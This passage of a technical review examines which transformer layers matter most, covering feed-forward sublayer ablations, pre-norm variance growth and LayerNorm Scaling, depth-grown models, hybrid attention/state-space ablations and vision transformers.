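| 285M, 2 units | −0.99% | +3.12% | +3.14% |
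| 285M, 4 units | −0.51% | +4.28% | +3.15% |
| 285M, 8 units | −2.59% | +3.18% | +1.65% |
| 1.2B, 1 unit | −1.39% | −0.70% | −0.48% |
| 1.2B, 2 units | −1.41% | +0.09% | −0.04% |
| 1.2B, 4 units | −2.13% | +0.04% | +0.62% |

The middle layout still helps the small model but not the large one. The 1.2-billion-parameter model's gain fell from +1.29% to −0.70% even with about as much training as before, so the training schedule seems to matter as much as the layout.

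A 1.2-billion-parameter model with no feed-forward sublayers in its first 12 layers, or with none in its first six and last six, performs about as well as a standard one. Yet in frozen models, these sublayers are among the most important. The feed-forward half of layer 0 was one of the three cornerstones of Llama-3-8B, and removing the last feed-forward sublayer of Llama2-7B raised the loss by 0.49 nats. The results are compatible if these sublayers compute something that other layers could have learned to compute, which means a high $I_k$ and a low $U_k$.

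Leaving the last 30% of layers without feed-forward sublayers was the only layout that did worse in every longer run. Late feed-forward capacity therefore seems more useful during training than early capacity, whereas the earliest layers usually rank as most important when layers are removed. Every layer kept its attention, so these experiments don't show whether a model could do without whole layers at either end.

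Ikeda and colleagues also calculated an importance score for each layer, which was highest in the middle of the stack. They divided each layout's loss of performance equally among the layers without feed-forward sublayers, then averaged each layer's shares over all the layouts. This method favours the middle layers, so the scores could peak there even if position made no difference. Layers near the centre lose their feed-forward sublayers only in layouts that confine these sublayers to half the stack or less, and such layouts tend to do badly wherever the sublayers are. Layers at the ends also lose theirs in the successful 70% and 90% layouts, which lowers their average scores. In the 12-layer model, for example, the layout with feed-forward sublayers only in the last 90% of layers gained 4.72%, which lowers the scores of the first two layers by 2.36 each before averaging.

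*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that part of a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its number of layers $L$, as $c/L$, probably because similar layers average out one another's errors. By this formula, training with 31 layers instead of 32 would raise the loss by $c/31 - c/32 = c/992$, or about 3% of the part that depends on depth. This is a rough estimate of how much a whole layer contributes, but the formula treats layers as interchangeable, so it can't show which position contributes most.

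### Where normalisation goes

Where a transformer applies normalisation may determine whether its early or late layers matter more. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that nearly half the layers of modern models contribute less than they should because of pre-norm. They removed single layers from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and found that many layers beyond the 18th hardly affected MMLU accuracy. In BERT-Large, which normalises after each residual addition, the deep layers mattered more than the early ones on a reading-comprehension test.

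BERT differs from the other models in many ways, so Sun, Song and colleagues also trained two LLaMA models with 130 million parameters that differed only in normalisation. Most layers after the first were dispensable in the pre-norm model, while in the post-norm model the early layers were dispensable and the deeper ones critical. This is good evidence that the design of the residual stream can reverse a profile, but the models were small and were tested on easy science questions, where their accuracy had little room to fall. Even a larger pre-norm model, with 250 million parameters, scored only 40% on that test after fine-tuning, and guessing would score about 25%.

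The choice of score also makes the late layers of large pre-norm models look less useful. Song and colleagues compared protocols and found that MMLU scores often don't reflect damage there. Chen and Wei measured perplexity and found that damage rose with depth in two 80-layer pre-norm models.

### The variance argument

Sun, Song and colleagues explain the weak deep layers by the growth of the residual stream. If $\sigma_l$ is the standard deviation of the stream's components at layer $l$, they prove under simplifying assumptions that $\sigma_l^2$ grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Each sublayer reads a copy of the stream divided by $\sigma_l$, so a change in the stream reaches it at only $1/\sigma_l$ of its size. The effect of a change at the first layer on the final output is therefore at most

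$$\prod_{l=1}^{L-1}\left(1 + \frac{A}{\sigma_l} + \frac{B}{\sigma_l^2}\right)$$

where $A$ and $B$ are constants. If $\sigma_l^2$ grows exponentially, the factors approach 1 so fast that the product stays below a fixed limit however deep the model is. Deep layers then pass changes on almost unaltered, nearly as if they were absent. In Llama2-7B, Sun, Song and colleagues did find that the response of deeper layers came closer to this.

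The argument has two gaps. First, exponential growth is only an upper limit, and the stream may grow much more slowly. Second, a layer that passes changes on unaltered can still add something useful. Its weaker response can come from dilution alone, because a change of fixed length changes the direction of a longer stream less. Yet in the earlier dilution example, every layer contributed equally to the final vector.

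The claim that deeper models use their layers less well has better support. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained pre-norm models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers. As depth increased, the variance at the last layer rose, individual layers had less effect, and swapping them did less harm.

### Scaling the normalised input

The remedy that Sun, Song and colleagues propose, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of the $l$-th layer by $1/\sqrt{l}$, counting from 1. The 16th layer thus receives an input a quarter of the usual length. In the 130-million model, this reduced the variance at the last layer from as much as 175 to about 25. It also lowered perplexity in every model in the table:

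| Model | Training tokens | Perplexity, pre-norm | Perplexity, scaled | Fall in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-130M | 2.2B | 26.73 | 25.76 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA-250M | 3.9B | 21.92 | 20.35 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA-350M | 6.0B | 19.58 | 18.20 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA-1B | 8.9B | 17.02 | 15.71 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6B | 20.62 | 19.57 | 0.05 |

In a model with 7 billion parameters, the loss fell from 2.69 to 2.50 after 20 billion tokens, which is very little training for a model of that size.

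It is not obvious why smaller inputs should make deep layers contribute more. In the dilution example, the last of 32 layers adds a vector 0.18 times as long as the stream. Multiplying each layer's output by $1/\sqrt{l}$ slows the stream's growth, but lowers the last layer's relative contribution to 0.08. Any benefit must therefore come from how the weights change during training. The model could also undo the scaling, because normalisation usually multiplies its output by a learned gain, so LayerNorm Scaling changes where training starts and how it proceeds, but not what the model can compute. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) suggests that ordinary pre-norm models use the learned gain to produce the large outputs that deep layers need to affect a long stream.

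Sun, Song and colleagues found a flatter removal profile in LLaMA-130M than in its pre-norm version. Accuracy losses were spread more evenly over the layers, and removing deep layers did more damage. They don't report the same comparison for their larger models.

Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) got a different result in a separate test at larger scale, reported in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, with and without the scaling. The scaling lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in the small model but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the large one. By two measures, the models with scaling used their late layers less. Their provisional predictions reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer, and they had a lower depth score, which is Csordás and colleagues' measure of how deep the layers that affect later tokens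 are.

The amount of training may explain part of the disagreement. The 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained on about 235 tokens per parameter, and LLaMA-1B on only about nine. Initialisation could also matter, since Sun, Song and colleagues warn that the scaling works less well with a common method that starts some weights smaller. The two groups also used different measures, provisional predictions and the depth score, and neither measures the damage from removing a layer. Comparing removal profiles of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with and without the scaling would be a fairer test of flattening.

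### Other residual designs

Several other designs normalise at different points or change the scale of the residual path. Mix-LN uses post-norm in some layers and pre-norm in the rest, while DeepNorm scales up the residual stream before applying post-norm. In Sun, Song and colleagues' comparison, Mix-LN beat pre-norm at 130 million and 250 million parameters, but both Mix-LN and DeepNorm failed to train at 350 million and above. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) normalises the input and output of each sublayer, with gains that start smaller in deeper models, mainly to keep training stable.

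*LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several of these designs in models with up to 512 layers. Post-norm diverged from 192 layers onwards, and LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96. Pre-norm stopped improving after 256 layers, while DeepNorm improved at every depth. The paper's own design had the lowest loss throughout, with the learning rate tuned separately for each method. These losses show how much each design benefits from extra depth, but models with the same loss can depend on their layers very differently.

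### Growing a model from the middle

Kapl and colleagues trained models that started with four layers and gained four more in the middle at each stage, copied from existing layers, until they reached full depth. The copies diverged as training continued. The finished 1.7-billion-parameter model had 24 layers and the same architecture as one trained at full depth from the start. Its loss was also the same, 1.96, with the better of two copying rules, and training took 23% less compute.

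The models nevertheless used their depth differently. On a task that requires finding the value of a variable, the ordinary model's provisional predictions reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' predictions kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more. On maths word problems, the better copying rule raised accuracy from 13.75% to 18.59%. The importance of late layers can therefore depend on the order in which training adds the layers, and not only on the architecture, the data and the final loss.

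Growth also left a repeating pattern of spikes in the effect of skipping a layer. Apart from the earliest layers, skipping the second layer of each four-layer block disturbed the processing of later tokens most. Single swaps did little harm except at the input layers, in both grown and ordinary models. The first layers therefore kept their special position even though growth greatly changed the role of the late ones.

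The repeated blocks resemble those of a looped transformer, which runs one block of layers several times with the same weights. Kapl and colleagues describe growth as a relaxed form of looping, because the copies may diverge. MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts model, also reuses its layers. Some looped designs, called recurrent-depth transformers, keep separate layers at the input and output and repeat only a core between them. This layout is based on the assumption that the ends need their own weights, but good performance doesn't confirm that assumption. Confirming it would require a comparison with a model of equal size and compute that puts the end layers' parameters into a larger repeated core. The grown models don't provide this comparison, because both copying rules insert new layers only in the middle.

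### Removing thirds of a hybrid model

In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 layers runs attention and a state-space component side by side. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* switched off one of the two in the early, middle or late third of the model:

| Component removed | Third | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 56.8% | 73.6% | 40% |
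| State-space | Early | 25.5% | 29.4% | 2% |
| State-space | Middle | 45.4% | 59.2% | 28% |
| State-space | Late | 53.8% | 67.6% | 16% |
| Attention | Early | 27.8% | 24.4% | 4% |
| Attention | Middle | 44.1% | 55.5% | 0% |
| Attention | Late | 55.3% | 65.9% | 26% |

The study concludes from the 0% on GSM8K that attention in the middle layers is specifically critical for mathematical reasoning. But each altered model answered only 50 GSM8K questions, so the scores with middle attention removed and with early attention removed differ by only two correct answers. The contrast with MMLU is better evidence for the claim. Removing middle attention eliminated about 40% of the model's advantage over guessing on MMLU and all of its accuracy on GSM8K, while removing early attention ruined performance on both. Errors that build up over long answers may also contribute to the GSM8K result.

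On MMLU, the damage falls steadily with depth for both components. On GSM8K, removing state-space components from the early, middle and late thirds lowers the score by 38, 12 and 24 points, which is a coarse U. The difference between the middle and late thirds is only six questions and could be chance. Removing late state-space components still lowers the score far more on GSM8K than on MMLU, where the drop is 3 points.

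The same study removed layers one at a time from Qwen3.5-0.8B, in which 18 layers use linear attention, a recurrent mechanism that needs less compute, and six use full attention. Layer 15 mattered most for accuracy on two multiple-choice tests, followed by layer 0. The profile therefore has isolated spikes, like the one Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in Mamba-370m.

Layer 0 of the Qwen model also dominates the perplexity results. In five trials that each removed six random layers, the one that removed layer 0 raised perplexity to 204,370, while the other four averaged 350. The study compares the mean of these trials with that of an ordinary transformer and finds the hybrid 119 times as tolerant, but nearly all of the hybrid's mean comes from that one trial. Six layers chosen at random from 24 include layer 0 a quarter of the time, so with so few trials the comparison could depend heavily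 on how often layer 0 was removed.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers process patches of an image instead of words, and no single profile of layer importance fits them all. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that removing single layers did less harm to larger models and to models trained only on a standard set of about a million images. Models trained first on larger collections were more fragile, possibly because they used more of their capacity. Wang and Tu's translation models also had fewer dispensable parts when trained on more data.

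Many experiments suggest that later layers matter more. In a model that processes images at several resolutions in turn, *Less is More* (2021) found that self-attention contributed little in the early stages but mattered in the later ones. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) replaced the contributions of more and more layers with their averages, starting from the last layer. Accuracy soon fell to zero in CLIP and DINOv2, but declined more gradually in models trained on the test's own image categories. In all six models, the first few layers contributed little to the output. This could still be consistent with language models, where early layers have small direct effects but large effects through later layers.

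The read-out also affects the end of the profile. Some vision transformers classify an image from one special token alone, so the last layer's changes to the patches cannot affect the answer. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) accordingly found that deleting patch features in that layer had no effect. In earlier layers, the most important blocks differed between models.

Newer work hasn't produced a common profile either. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) reviews studies of layer similarity in vision transformers and finds the pattern varies with architecture, training method and size. *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers* (2026) says that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had systematically removed individual attention and feed-forward sublayers from different types of vision transformer without compensating for the loss.

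### When the profile appears

The loss profile can't be U-shaped before training. A language model with random weights normally gives every token nearly the same probability, and removing a layer leaves the predictions nearly uniform. The loss therefore barely changes, and the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions is close to zero. An untrained network can still have a profile in a weaker sense, because removing an early layer changes the input of every later one and may turn the final vector further than removing a late layer would. This effect would make layers at the start of the network appear more important, but not those at the end.

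The growth of the residual stream, one proposed cause of weak deep layers, appears early in training. In Sun, Song and colleagues' 130-million-parameter pre-norm model, the variance in the deeper layers began to rise sharply after about 2,000 of 10,000 training steps, while the variance in the shallow layers stayed fairly stable. This does not establish whether the removal profile changes at the same time. Researchers could test that with Pythia, whose developers released many intermediate versions of each model, by removing each layer at successive stages of training and checking whether the peak at layer 0 forms before the rise at the end.

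*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) instead uses probes to follow individual layers through training. The probes test whether a layer's vectors reveal who did what to whom in a sentence. Of four small models, the smallest had its best final score at the second layer, the next at the last layer, and the two largest at the fifth and seventh. Even a complete record of probe scores would show when information becomes readable at a layer, not when the model starts to depend on that layer.
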